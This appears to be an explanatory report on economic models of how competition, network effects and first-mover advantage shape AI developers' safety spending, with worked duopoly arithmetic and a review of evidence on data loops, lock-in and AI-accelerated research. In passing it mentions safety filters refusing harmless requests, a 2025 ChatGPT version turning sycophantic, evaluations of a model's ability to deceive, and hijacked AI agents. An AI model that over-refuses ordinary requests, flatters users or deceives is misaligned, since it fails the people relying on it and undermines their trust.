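# Safety investment and quality competition between AI developers under network effects and first-mover advantage

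## What the models describe: two AI developers, safety spending and users

AI developers compete for users and decide how much to spend on safety, for instance on testing a system before release or on filters that block dangerous requests. Economists and computer scientists use small mathematical models, often with only two firms, to study how the competition affects this spending. The central question is whether competition makes the leading developer spend too little on safety, and whether its rival then spends even less.

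Much of the published work models a race rather than a market. In the race models that Bova, Di Stefano and Han review in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), AI companies typically compete by sacrificing safety, under a wide range of assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (late 2026) treats this as a familiar mechanism. In one race model, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence, a system that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, according to the University of Chicago's summary, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

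In a race of this kind, however, the developers compete for a prize and have no customers. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions may lose customers if its chatbot gives dangerous advice, so safety spending can win business as well as slow the company down. Results about races therefore don't automatically apply to a market where developers compete for users.

### Two sellers and two stages

A duopoly is a market with two sellers. Each seller's best choice depends on what the other does, which makes the situation a game in the mathematical sense. In a two-stage game, the players make one kind of decision, see each other's choices, and then make a second kind.

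Suppose there are two bakeries on the same street. In January, each baker decides whether to buy a better oven, which costs 15 a day. After that, both set the price of bread every morning. A baker can't tell whether the oven pays for itself without knowing what those prices will be, so it makes sense to work out the prices first. Before the cost of the oven, each bakery earns 100 a day if both or neither have one, because customers split the same way in either case. If only one bakery has the oven, it earns 130 and the other earns 80.

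In January, each baker does better by buying the oven, whatever the other does. Buying leaves 115 a day instead of 100 if the rival has no oven, and 85 instead of 80 if the rival has one. So both buy, and both end up with 85 a day, when they would have had 100 if neither had bought.

Game theorists call this backward induction, which means solving the last stage first and using the answer to solve the stage before it. The method rules out plans that a firm would drop when the time came, such as keeping prices high while a rival undercuts them. In the AI models, safety spending takes the place of the oven and comes before prices, because a company can change a subscription price in a day but needs much longer to build a testing programme. The same method works for longer games, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses it to solve one with four stages. A provider of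 a language model first chooses its safety spending. The firms that build on the model then bargain over fees, add their own safety spending, and finally decide how much to produce.

Sometimes one firm also decides before the other within a stage. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) covers the textbook case, the Stackelberg duopoly, in which two companies make the same good at the same cost and one sets its output first, knowing how the other will respond. The first company produces twice as much as the second and earns twice the profit, solely because it could commit to its output first. In the AI setting, "leader" instead means the developer with a head start in users, and "follower" means its rival. This leader may or may not choose its safety level first.

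### What attracts users

Quality (q) is how useful and capable users find a product, apart from its safety. For a coding assistant, for example, it includes whether the assistant fixes a bug and how long that takes. Safety investment (s) is spending that lowers the chance of failures and misuse, or the harm they do. One example is spending on the tests that Bova and colleagues study, in which evaluators try to find out how dangerous a model's abilities are, including its ability to deceive or to do research and development on its own.

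Safety measures can lower quality. An AI system with stricter filters may refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones, and an extra month of testing delays improvements for users by a month. Tsoy leaves this tradeoff out, on the grounds that firms have already decided how cautious they want the system to be, and that more safety data only helps them reach that level more accurately.

A product has a network effect (n) if it becomes more valuable to each user as its share of users grows. Telephones are the classic example. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a government-initiated review of the evidence by 96 experts, describes a version for AI in which users generate data that the developer can use to retrain the system and improve it for everyone.

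The network effect gives users a direct reason to prefer the larger developer, unlike economies of scale, which AI also has. Bengio cites an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, against a few cents for answering a query. A larger developer can spread the training cost over more customers, which lowers the average cost per customer but doesn't by itself make the product better for them.

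The installed base (b) is the set of users the leader already has when competition starts. First-mover advantage is the extra users or profit a developer keeps because it released first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, trace this advantage to several sources, including the data loop just described, a laboratory's use of better models to speed up its own research, and switching costs. For example, users who change provider lose an assistant that has learned their habits. A large installed base doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage, though, because the leader might lose most of its users if they could quickly move their history to a rival.

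### Who gets hurt

Some failures hurt the person using the product. Tsoy imagines a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The customer is harmed and complains, which damages the agency's reputation. A leak of private conversations works in much the same way. If users notice that one product has fewer of these failures, they will pay more for it or switch to it, so the developer has a commercial reason to spend on safety. However, users may not notice the difference, because it is hard to see that a leak has been prevented.

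Other harm falls on people who are neither the user nor the firm. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of systems that let someone create intimate images of a person without consent. The victim may never have used the product, and a user who wants the images would prefer a developer without safeguards against this. Competition for users therefore gives a developer no reward for preventing this kind of harm, and with some users it rewards leaving the safeguards out.

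Many safety measures protect both users and other people. Securing an AI agent against hijackers, for example, keeps its owner's email private and also protects the owner's contacts. A market may supply some of this security because it benefits the owner, but nobody in the transaction pays for the benefit to the contacts.

### Too little compared with what?

"Under-investment" means nothing until one names a benchmark, and three are in use.

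The social optimum is the level of safety that maximises the total benefit to firms, users and outsiders, after costs. It matters most for public policy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because a monopolist would also tend to neglect harm to outsiders. To isolate that effect, economists use the level that maximises the two firms' joint profit, which is what a single owner of both would choose. Choi and colleagues, who study when developers release their systems, first compare competition with joint profit, then consider social welfare. The last benchmark is the rival's level. It's the easiest to observe but the least informative, since two equally careless firms would have the same level of safety.

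In the bakery example, competition led both bakers to buy ovens, although a single owner of both shops would have bought none. The bakers over-invested by the joint-profit benchmark, but their customers got better bread at no extra cost and might not consider the investment excessive.

Tsoy finds the same pattern for AI safety among firms that build products on one provider's language model. With two such firms, and products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas give incentives to reduce accident costs in the ratio 2 to 2.7 to 3.5 for maximum joint profit, competition and maximum welfare, respectively. A competing firm spends more than a single owner of both products would because a safer product takes business from the other firm, and a single owner gains nothing from moving customers between its own products. The competing firm still spends less than the welfare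 optimum because it ignores part of what customers gain.

With two firms, this order holds for every degree of similarity the model allows. With more firms it can change, and four firms selling close substitutes can spend more than even the welfare optimum. But Tsoy's measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, and the model deals with everyday errors rather than catastrophes. Counting harm to outsiders as well would raise the social optimum, perhaps so far that the four firms would be spending too little. The provider of the underlying model that firms build on may spend less than either optimum, because it recovers only part of the value of its safety work through the fees it negotiates.

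The second half of the central question is about the rival, which can under-match the leader in two ways. A follower under-matches in level if it is less safe than the leader. It under-matches in response if it answers a rise in the leader's safety with a smaller rise, or with a cut. Suppose the leader raises its safety from 10 to 12 on some scale. A follower that goes from 6 to 9 is still less safe than the leader but has more than matched the increase. If the follower instead drops from 14 to 13, it has under-matched in response even though it is still safer than the leader.

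Economists call two firms' investments strategic complements if more investment by one makes the other want to invest more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to invest less. According to the University of Chicago, in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, a company that credibly commits to moving slowly and safely leads its competitors to slow down too, so safety is a strategic complement in that model. This result does not establish whether safety is also a complement in a market for users.

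### The International AI Safety Reports on market incentives

The best-known statement that AI markets discourage safety is in Bengio's 2025 report. Bengio argues that because developing a leading model is very expensive and serving one more user is cheap, the market can become "winner takes all", with one company capturing most of the customers even if they only slightly prefer its product. A small lead is then very valuable, so if a developer can gain one by testing less thoroughly, it has a strong incentive to do so, as do its rivals. Bengio concludes that firms in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects "tend to under-invest in safety measures", and that general-purpose AI is such a market.

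The argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it, as Bengio partly concedes. Direct studies of safety investment in the AI market "are currently lacking", and the case rests on economic theory and on other industries. The four works cited for the main claim concern labour standards, pollution standards, the economics of platforms and the sharing of intellectual property. The most concrete example is early commercial aviation, where airlines with thin profit margins sometimes skimped on safety procedures to keep fares down. Airlines had high fixed costs, but the example doesn't show that network effects played a part. Bengio uses social media to illustrate how a large user base attracts more users, but this is evidence of a network effect, not of its effect on safety spending. Bengio also acknowledges the counterargument that releasing risky models can damage users' trust and a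 company's reputation, which in the long run might matter more to the company than the short-term pressure.

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues name their benchmark, the socially optimal level of risk mitigation, and put more weight on harm to third parties and on harm that is delayed or hard to trace. They don't mention network effects in their discussion of market failures. They write that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a developer which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. For the point about market share, they cite a model of an idealised race and a paper on cooperation between developers, neither of which measures lost customers. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence on how well these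 work over time and nobody knows how fully companies keep their voluntary commitments.

Both reports propose a mechanism by which network effects could lower safety spending in AI, but neither establishes that they do. A small model can at least show the conditions under which the mechanism would work.

### The worked duopoly

Published models each cover part of the problem. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), for example, a general-purpose developer invests in performance and safety before a specialist firm builds on the result, so the two firms form a supply chain and do not compete for the same users. The worked duopoly combines safety spending, network effects and a head start in a simple example with two direct competitors. It is an illustration assembled from standard textbook parts, not a published finding, and its numbers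 are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for real companies.

The model has two developers, the leader L and the follower F. Users are spread along a line according to their tastes, with those best suited by L's product at one end and those best suited by F's at the other. The firms compete mainly for users near the middle, who could choose either product. Each user picks one product after weighing its quality, its price, how well it suits them, how many other people use it, and whatever they can perceive of its safety. The leader already has some users when the game begins, which makes its product more attractive to new ones.

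In the first stage, both firms choose how much to invest in safety. Each further unit of safety costs more than the one before and may reduce quality. In the second stage, the firms see each other's safety levels and set prices, and then users choose. Backward induction first finds the prices and user numbers that would follow from any pair of safety levels, and then the safety levels each firm would choose knowing this. Harm to outsiders affects neither users' choices nor the firms' profits, so it does not influence the firms' decisions and matters only when comparing the result with the social optimum.

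## How quality, network size and a head start set demand and prices

Backward induction starts with the second stage of the two-developer example, when safety levels are already fixed and each developer sets a price.

### Users on a line

The idea of placing customers along a line comes from the economist Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929). In the duopoly models he objected to, every buyer went to the cheapest seller, so a firm could take all of its rival's business by charging slightly less. He argued that real customers often stay with a slightly more expensive seller because the shop is nearer, the service is better, or the owner is a relative or a fellow Baptist. He placed buyers evenly along a street with two shops and used the cost of carrying goods home to represent all these reasons. A shop that raises its price a little then loses only the customers near the boundary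 between the two shops' markets.

In Hotelling's numerical example, the street is 35 units long and carrying goods costs 1 per unit of distance. The first shop stands 4 units from one end, and the second stands 1 unit from the other end. The first shop has the better position, so it charges 36 and earns 648, while the second charges 34 and earns 578. If both shops stood equally far from their ends, both would charge 35, so the first shop's 3-unit advantage in position raises its own price by 1 and lowers its rival's by 1. The same one-third rule applies in the worked duopoly later in this report.

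Hotelling also concluded that competitors tend to move towards each other and become too alike. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that this conclusion is invalid, because no pair of prices is stable when the sellers are too close together. The worked duopoly avoids this problem by fixing the firms at opposite ends.

Its line has length 1, with the leader L at position 0 and the follower F at position 1. A user's position describes taste, such as a preference for one assistant's style of writing. A user at a given distance from firm i who buys its product gets a benefit of

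v + q_i + φθs_i + n(share_i + b_i) − p_i − t·distance

Here v is the basic value of having any such product, and it is large enough that everyone buys one. Quality after subtracting the capability lost to safety, κs_i, is q_i. The value of the safety that users perceive is φθs_i. The network term counts the firm's share of new users plus its installed base, with b in the same units, so b = 0.5 means that the leader already has half as many users as are now choosing a product. The follower has no installed base, and the leader's existing users bring in no money at this stage. The user pays the price p_i and loses t per unit of distance from their preferred kind of product. Serving a user costs the firms nothing.

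### From tastes to market shares

A user at some position x on the line finds the two products equally good. Everyone to the left of x chooses L and everyone to the right chooses F, so x is also the leader's share of new users.

To find x, set the two benefits equal. The basic value v cancels. Everything else that favours the leader before prices and tastes goes into its total advantage:

A = nb + (q_L − q_F) + φθ(s_L − s_F)

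Because quality is already net of κs_i, an extra unit of safety raises the leader's advantage by w = φθ − κ, which can be negative. The condition for the user at x is then

A + n(2x − 1) + p_F − p_L − t(2x − 1) = 0

The quantity 2x − 1 appears twice. It is the leader's share minus the follower's, which determines the extra network benefit of choosing L, and it is also how much further the user at x is from L than from F. The network effect and the taste cost therefore pull against each other, and only the difference between them matters. With τ = t − n, the leader's share is

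x = 1/2 + (A + p_F − p_L)/(2τ)

Users who care how many others choose the same product have to predict what those others will do. The derivation used the true share in place of this prediction, which assumes that users predict correctly. This assumption is known as fulfilled expectations, and it is central to *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985).

Suppose that t = 2, n = 1 and A = 0.9, so that τ = 1, and that the leader charges 1.3 and the follower 0.7. If users expected the firms to split the market evenly, 57.5% of them would choose the leader. If they expected the leader to get 65%, exactly 65% would choose it. Only the second case is an equilibrium, because users' expectations must be correct. Katz and Shapiro accept that consumers could be wrong about network sizes in the short run, but they impose this condition to narrow down the possible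 outcomes.

They had in mind other products besides telephones, since a popular computer attracts more software and a popular car is easier to get repaired. In their model the products are identical except for the size of their networks, and firms choose how much to sell and prices adjust to match. The worked duopoly keeps their treatment of expectations but takes differences in taste and direct price-setting from Hotelling. This combination is common enough to be a classroom exercise. In *ECON 321, Class 19*, a set of course notes from Wesleyan University, two networks sit at the ends of a line and students are to assume that the taste cost is larger than the network effect.

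### Prices and profits

Each firm's profit is its price times its share, before it pays for safety. For the leader this is

p_L × [1/2 + (A + p_F − p_L)/(2τ)]

A higher price brings in more from each user but drives some users away. The leader's best price is the one at which a small change in either direction no longer helps, which means that the derivative of profit with respect to p_L is zero. Doing the same for the follower gives two equations:

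p_L = (τ + A + p_F)/2 and p_F = (τ − A + p_L)/2

Each firm charges more when its rival does. Substituting one equation into the other gives the equilibrium prices:

p_L = τ + A/3 and p_F = τ − A/3

Putting these into the formula for x gives the leader a share of 1/2 + A/(6τ). Price times share is then (3τ + A)²/(18τ) for the leader and (3τ − A)²/(18τ) for the follower.

With τ = 1 and A = 0.9, the leader charges 1.3, wins 65% of new users and earns 0.845. The follower charges 0.7, wins 35% and earns 0.245. The leader can't earn more by changing its price while the follower charges 0.7. Charging 1.2 would raise its share to 70% and charging 1.4 would lower it to 60%, but either would reduce its profit to 0.84.

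The leader uses most of its advantage to charge more. Apart from differences in taste, its product is worth 0.9 more to users than the follower's, but they pay 0.6 more for it. The remaining 0.3 raises the leader's share above one half. For any lead small enough to leave the follower some users, two-thirds of the lead goes into the price gap and one-third is left to attract users.

### Why network effects sharpen price competition and widen a lead

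Suppose the leader cuts its price by 0.1 and the follower doesn't react. With t = 2 and no network effect, the cut brings the leader an extra 2.5% of all new users. The follower's share falls by as much, so the gap between the networks grows by 5 points. With n = 1, this wider gap raises the value of the leader's product relative to the follower's by 0.05, which attracts another 1.25% of users. Those users attract another 0.625%, and so on. Each round is n/t times as large as the one before, in this case half, so the total gain is 5%.

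The network effect has doubled the number of users a price cut attracts, so both firms have more reason to cut prices. It also doubles the effect of any other advantage, since a quality lead of 0.1 attracts as many users as a price cut of 0.1. Stronger network effects therefore lower both firms' prices and give the leader a larger share for the same advantage. The table holds the taste cost at 2 and the leader's advantage at 0.9, assuming that all of the advantage comes from quality.

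| Network effect n | Effective differentiation τ | Prices, L and F | Shares, L and F | Profits, L and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.30 and 1.70 | 57.5% and 42.5% | 1.32 and 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.30 and 0.70 | 65% and 35% | 0.845 and 0.245 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 80% and 20% | 0.64 and 0.04 |

The leader's profit falls as its share grows. It earns more with 57.5% of users in a market where they are hard to move than with 80% in one where they move easily. The follower's profit falls by a much larger proportion, to almost nothing in the last row.

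An installed base, by contrast, is worth nb to new users, so its value rises with the network effect. If the advantage of 0.9 comes entirely from an installed base of 0.9, raising n from 1 to 1.5 raises A to 1.35. The leader's share rises to 95% and its profit to about 0.90, while the follower earns almost nothing. A developer with a better product but few existing users therefore has reason to dislike strong network effects, while one with a large head start may welcome them.

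### Tipping to one firm

A market tips when one firm takes all the new users. In the worked duopoly this can happen in two ways.

The first is that the leader's advantage reaches 3τ. The follower's equilibrium price is then zero, and it still attracts nobody. In the table's example, where A stays at 0.9, this happens when τ falls to 0.3, at a network effect of 1.7. The leader then charges 0.6 and earns less from the whole market than it did from 65% of it when n was 1, because the follower's free offer still holds its price down. If the advantage grows beyond 3τ, the leader can charge A − τ, the highest price at which even the user whose tastes best suit F will choose L.

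The second threshold is n = t, where the network effect equals the taste cost. Each round of users attracting further users is then as large as the one before, so the chain no longer dies out. Differences in taste stop protecting either firm, and the leader wins every user as long as its price is less than A above the follower's. This brings back the all-or-nothing competition that Hotelling wanted to avoid. A leader with any advantage reaches the first threshold before the second.

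If n is larger than t, the formula for shares no longer describes a stable outcome, and customers' expectations can determine which firm wins. Let n = 3 and t = 2, keep the leader's advantage at 0.9, and let both firms charge the same price. If everyone expects the leader to win the whole market, even the customer whose tastes best fit the follower's product prefers the leader, by 0.9 + 3 − 2 = 1.9. If everyone expects the follower to win it, even the customer whose tastes best fit the leader's product prefers the follower, by 3 − 0.9 − 2 = 0.1. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the second gives the whole market to the less attractive product.

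Katz and Shapiro also found multiple equilibria. When products are incompatible, their model always has an equilibrium in which all firms sell equal amounts. If the network effect is strong enough, it also has equilibria in which only one firm, which could be any of them, sells anything. They suggest that a firm's reputation may determine which equilibrium occurs, and that IBM's reputation as a market leader may explain its rapid rise in personal computers.

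A one-firm market isn't necessarily bad for total welfare, since everyone shares one large network. Suleymanova and Wey's *On the (Mis-) Alignment of Consumer and Social Welfare* studies price competition between two incompatible networks and finds that social welfare is highest when the firms' market shares are unequal, but consumers do best when the shares are equal. In a survey of switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer warn that entry is hard once a market has tipped, and often too hard if the products are incompatible.

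### When expectations don't respond to prices

The analysis so far requires a user who sees a price cut to work out immediately how many others it will attract. This is a strong assumption, because someone choosing a chatbot subscription may know its price without considering how a discount would change the number of subscribers.

Users can instead form their expectations before they see prices. Economists call these expectations passive, and those that adjust to prices responsive. Passive expectations can still prove correct in equilibrium, but a firm can't change them by cutting its price. Katz and Shapiro use passive expectations in their main model, so firms take them as given when choosing how much to sell. In an appendix, firms commit to their sales before consumers decide, and total output rises because each firm takes into account that a larger network makes its product worth more.

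In the worked duopoly, passive expectations remove the chain of extra users that follows a price cut. A cut of 0.1 now attracts only the first 2.5%, so the taste cost t replaces τ as the measure of how easily users move. The expected network still adds to the leader's appeal, but as a fixed amount. Solving for prices and then requiring expectations to be correct gives the leader a share of

1/2 + A/(2(3t − n))

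With the usual numbers, the leader's share is 59%, not 65%. The leader charges 2.36 and earns a profit of about 1.39, while the follower charges 1.64 and earns about 0.67. These prices are close to those without any network effect, 2.30 and 1.70, so most of the fierce price competition in the worked duopoly comes from users' response to prices, not from their liking for large networks as such.

Tipping also requires a much stronger network effect. With a quality lead of 0.9, the network effect must reach 5.1 before the leader takes every new user, compared with 1.7 under responsive expectations. Once it reaches 6.9, the follower could take the whole market instead if users expected that from the start.

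*Price competition in a differentiated products duopoly under network effects* (Griva and Vettas, 2011) presents the published model closest to the worked duopoly, and its conclusions are similar. In it, two firms sell products that differ in both taste and quality. When prices don't influence expectations, the firms may share the market, or one firm, possibly the lower-quality one, may capture all of it. When prices do influence expectations, competition is more intense and the high-quality firm tends to get a larger share. Strong network effects produce a range of equilibria, but if expectations must change smoothly as prices change, the only remaining equilibrium is one in which a single firm takes the whole market.

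Reality probably lies between the two cases, and Suleymanova and Wey (2010) model a mixture of the two in *On the role of consumer expectations in markets with network effects*. When users' expectations are more stubborn, demand responds less to prices and competition is weaker. The two firms also share the market in a unique equilibrium under a wider range of conditions.

Firms may therefore care about how much users know. Hagiu and Hałaburda (2014), in *Information and Two-Sided Platform Profits*, study platforms that serve both users and application developers. Users who know what developers pay can predict how many applications there will be. A monopoly platform prefers users to have this information, because a price cut then raises demand more and the platform keeps the whole gain. Hagiu and Hałaburda show that competing platforms earn more when users are less informed, because informed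 users intensify price competition.

The duopoly example assumes responsive expectations, meaning that users take into account how prices affect market shares. This assumption makes network effects as strong as they can be in this kind of model. If AI users pay little attention to how prices affect market shares, prices will fall less than in the example, and a given lead will shift market shares less.

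### When firms choose quality

The derivation took quality as given, but firms choose it knowing that it will affect prices. The classic analysis is *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982). In its model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose the quality of their product, then set prices. Consumers all agree on which product is better, but richer consumers will pay more for the improvement. The highest income is between two and four times the lowest.

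Two firms in this market choose different qualities, because price competition would otherwise drive both prices down to cost, which is zero in the model. Richer customers buy the better product at a high price, and poorer customers buy the other at a low price. Both firms earn more as the better product improves. For example, if incomes run from 1 to 3 and having no product counts as quality 1, raising the better product from quality 3 to quality 4 while the other stays at 2 increases the better firm's revenue by half. The rival's revenue doubles, though from a very low level.

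This couldn't happen in the worked duopoly, where every user would pay the same amount for an improvement. There, an improvement that raises the leader's advantage from 0.9 to 1.2 raises its profit from 0.845 to 0.98 and cuts the follower's from 0.245 to 0.18. The worked duopoly fits better when users would pay similar amounts for quality. If those amounts differ a lot, a follower may prefer to stay behind, a motive that the worked duopoly leaves out.

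In Shaked and Sutton's model, when three or more firms enter the market, competition pushes them all to the highest possible quality and drives their profits to zero. Firms foresee this, so only two enter if there is even a small entry cost.

Other models add network effects to this kind of quality choice. In Cheng and Chan's *Quality Competition and Market-Share Leadership in Network Industries* (2022), stronger network effects widen the quality gap between firms that set prices but narrow it between firms that choose quantities. Both results assume that improving quality brings significant network benefits.

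Baake and Boom (2001), in *Vertical product differentiation, network externalities, and compatibility decisions*, also let the firms connect their networks. Two firms first choose quality, then decide whether to provide an adapter that makes their products compatible. The adapter requires both firms' agreement. They then set prices, and consumers buy. The high-quality firm would prefer incompatible products, but in equilibrium the firms always provide the adapter. Baake and Boom find that welfare is higher with the adapter, and that regulating compatibility can raise welfare further only when the firms have made their qualities too different.

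The worked duopoly suggests one reason a leader might agree to connect its network to its rival's. Suppose that the firms have equal quality and safety, and that an adapter lets every user benefit from both networks, including the leader's installed base. The adapter removes the leader's network advantage but raises effective differentiation from 1 to 2, so both firms charge 2 and earn 1. A leader with an installed base of 0.9 would gain from the adapter, because it earns only 0.845 without it. With an installed base of 1.5, it would earn 1.125 by staying incompatible, and would refuse. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with large existing networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would raise total welfare, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

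## How strong network effects and first-mover advantages are in AI markets

Economists have no good measurements of the network effect or the value of an installed base for AI products, but the worked duopoly shows how much the leader's advantage depends on them. Suppose the two firms offer equal quality and safety, and the leader starts with almost as many users as are now choosing a product (b = 0.9). If the network effect is half the taste cost, as in most of the earlier examples, the leader wins 65% of new users. If it is only a tenth of the taste cost, the leader wins less than 52%, and an installed base more than three times as large would raise this to only about 56%.

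Chatbots have little of the direct network effect that telephones have. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when someone else joins. A network effect would have to arise indirectly, through the data users generate or the software developers they attract. A head start can also help for reasons unrelated to network size.

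### User data

Users' data can improve a product, which attracts more users and so brings in more data. Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland point out in an article for the Network Law Review that a growing user base also makes expensive training easier to afford. If this loop is strong enough, a developer with many users could hold off a rival that has a better product.

Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, consider whether such loops could tip the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. The answer depends largely on how quickly the returns to additional data fall. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if those returns fall fast enough. Suppose each doubling of data adds one point of quality, and the leader has data from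 800 million users and the follower from 100 million, which puts the leader three points ahead. If both then add 100 million users, the follower gains one point and the leader less than a fifth of a point.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) go further in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, arguing that user data is no longer central to progress. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more human writing. Since then, the main method has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers now most need a large supply of good problems and virtual environments, which their engineers can build without any users. Goldstein and Salib add that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT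 became sycophantic.

Contracts also weaken the data loop, because the major developers promise many business customers not to train their base models on those customers' data. But the case against data loops rests mostly on reasoning about how training works, and there is little direct evidence either way. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, found few empirical studies of data network effects in any industry. Goldstein and Salib also accept that user data could become important again. For example, a model learning to do an electrician's job might have to watch real jobs by video and direct a person doing the work.

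### Developer ecosystems

Popular computers attract more software, and OpenAI has tried to create the same effect for ChatGPT. It launched custom versions of ChatGPT in November 2023, and people built more than 100,000 of them within a year. In October 2025 it began to let companies such as Spotify, Expedia and Canva run their services inside ChatGPT conversations. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) compares this arrangement to an app store.

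An app store gives its owner an advantage only if the apps are hard to get elsewhere. Spotify has an interest in working with every popular assistant, and business customers also tend to use more than one model. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) asked organisations about the AI tools they use. Of the 281 that answered this question, 80% used products based on at least two foundation models, and 38% used four or more.

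Those percentages probably overstate how freely businesses in general move between providers. The survey went to the mailing list of Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, whose subscribers are likely to be unusually interested in technology, and only 0.5% responded. Three of the four researchers had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on antitrust questions about AI. An organisation that uses four AI tools may also depend completely on one for programming and another for customer service.

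### Memory, habit and know-how

Switching costs keep existing users with a product even if its size does nothing to attract new ones. Küsters and Kullas note that users who switch to a rival assistant can't transfer the context their old one has accumulated about them. Flat monthly fees also discourage people from paying for two assistants at once.

The best evidence of inertia comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models and switch between them easily. A study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, reported by Küsters and Kullas, found that closed models still handled 80% of the usage there, at about six times the average price of open models, which anyone can download and run. Customers often chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on performance tests. Nagle and Yue estimate that this cost users $24.8 billion in 2025.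 Extrapolating from OpenRouter is risky because it handles only about 1% of the market. Some customers may also have been paying for reliability or data protection, which performance tests don't measure.

Another study of OpenRouter, by Malika Aubakirova and colleagues, suggests that this inertia benefits models that are the first to do a particular job well enough. Some groups of users stayed with such a model for a long time because they had built their systems around it. If this is typical, a company can gain a first-mover advantage years after the market opens by being first to make AI work for a new task.

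In the worked duopoly, attachment of this kind can be more profitable than a large network. The leader earns 1.32 if there is no network effect and all the users now choosing have a history with it that is worth 0.9 to them. It earns only 0.845 if the same advantage comes from an installed base and a network effect of 1, because the network effect also pushes prices down. But switching costs don't help attract people who have never used the product.

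### How lock-in affects a leader's openness

Businesses that build on a model also learn how it fails and how best to instruct it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this form of lock-in, which it calls a data flywheel, in a two-period game. An incumbent developer licenses its model to a deployer, a company that adapts it into a product for end users, such as a coding assistant.

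In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low licence fee and decides how much to reveal about its model. Revealing more makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the deployer improves its product more, people use it more, and the incumbent collects more in fees. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model at the low fee. The entrant has learned from what the incumbent revealed, so its model is also cheaper to adapt. The experience that the deployer gained in the first period helps protect the incumbent against the entrant.

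By the second period, neither developer has a reason to hold anything back, so both choose maximum openness. The incumbent also has to match the low fee. The deployer then stays with the incumbent if

k × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

where k is the strength of the lock-in. Openness increases both sides of this condition, since it encourages use but also helps the entrant. In the cases that Xu and colleagues consider, it helps the entrant more, so there is a limit beyond which the incumbent loses the deployer. Below that limit, more openness always earns the incumbent more, and the same is true above it. It therefore either goes exactly to the limit and keeps the deployer, or opens completely and gives up the second period.

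The table applies the model's formulas to one of the paper's own sets of numbers, in which openness can range from 0 to 1.5.

| Strength of lock-in k | Incumbent's strategy | Licence fee | Openness | Keeps the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | No |
| 0.22 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.38 | Yes |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Yes |

As lock-in gets stronger, the incumbent's openness falls sharply and then rises again. When lock-in is weak, keeping the deployer would require so much secrecy that the incumbent prefers to earn what it can in the first period. At intermediate strength, the incumbent finds it worthwhile to be secretive to keep the entrant out. When lock-in is strong, the incumbent can charge a low fee and reveal a lot, because the additional use increases lock-in by more than the disclosure helps the entrant.

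This also means that if lock-in is strong enough, a rule requiring full openness makes the incumbent give up on the second period and charge the high fee, and total welfare falls.

Xu and colleagues cite OpenAI as an example of the Defend strategy and Meta, which let most companies use its Llama models for free, as an example of Dominate. The Meta example is doubtful. Korinek and Vipra attribute Meta's openness to its late start and its advertising business, which giving away a model didn't threaten. Meta was behind the best developers at the time, so it was hardly an incumbent confident of keeping its customers. Still, Xu and colleagues' model gives a reason not to assume that a leader's behaviour changes steadily as its advantage grows.

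### AI that speeds up its own development

Korinek and Vipra warn that an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer uses its models to build better ones, could carry the leading laboratory further and further ahead, as long as progress doesn't become harder too quickly. In the worked duopoly, this loop would widen the quality gap even without a network effect.

Their example was Google, where AI produced more than a quarter of new code at the time. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. More code doesn't mean proportionally faster research, but a change this large makes the loop much more than a theoretical possibility.

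Whether using AI to speed up AI research favours the leader depends on how much followers can copy. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other laboratories that trained their own models on Claude's answers. That would be roughly $2 billion of the $33 billion it took in during the first nine months of the year. Followers can also use their own capable models to speed up their work. But if AI doubles the pace of progress, a follower that remains six months behind faces as large a gap in capability as one that was a year behind before.

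### The cost of competing

Korinek and Vipra argue that the cost of the best models is rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. They add that the market is growing too, and that it's unclear whether the market or the cost will grow faster.

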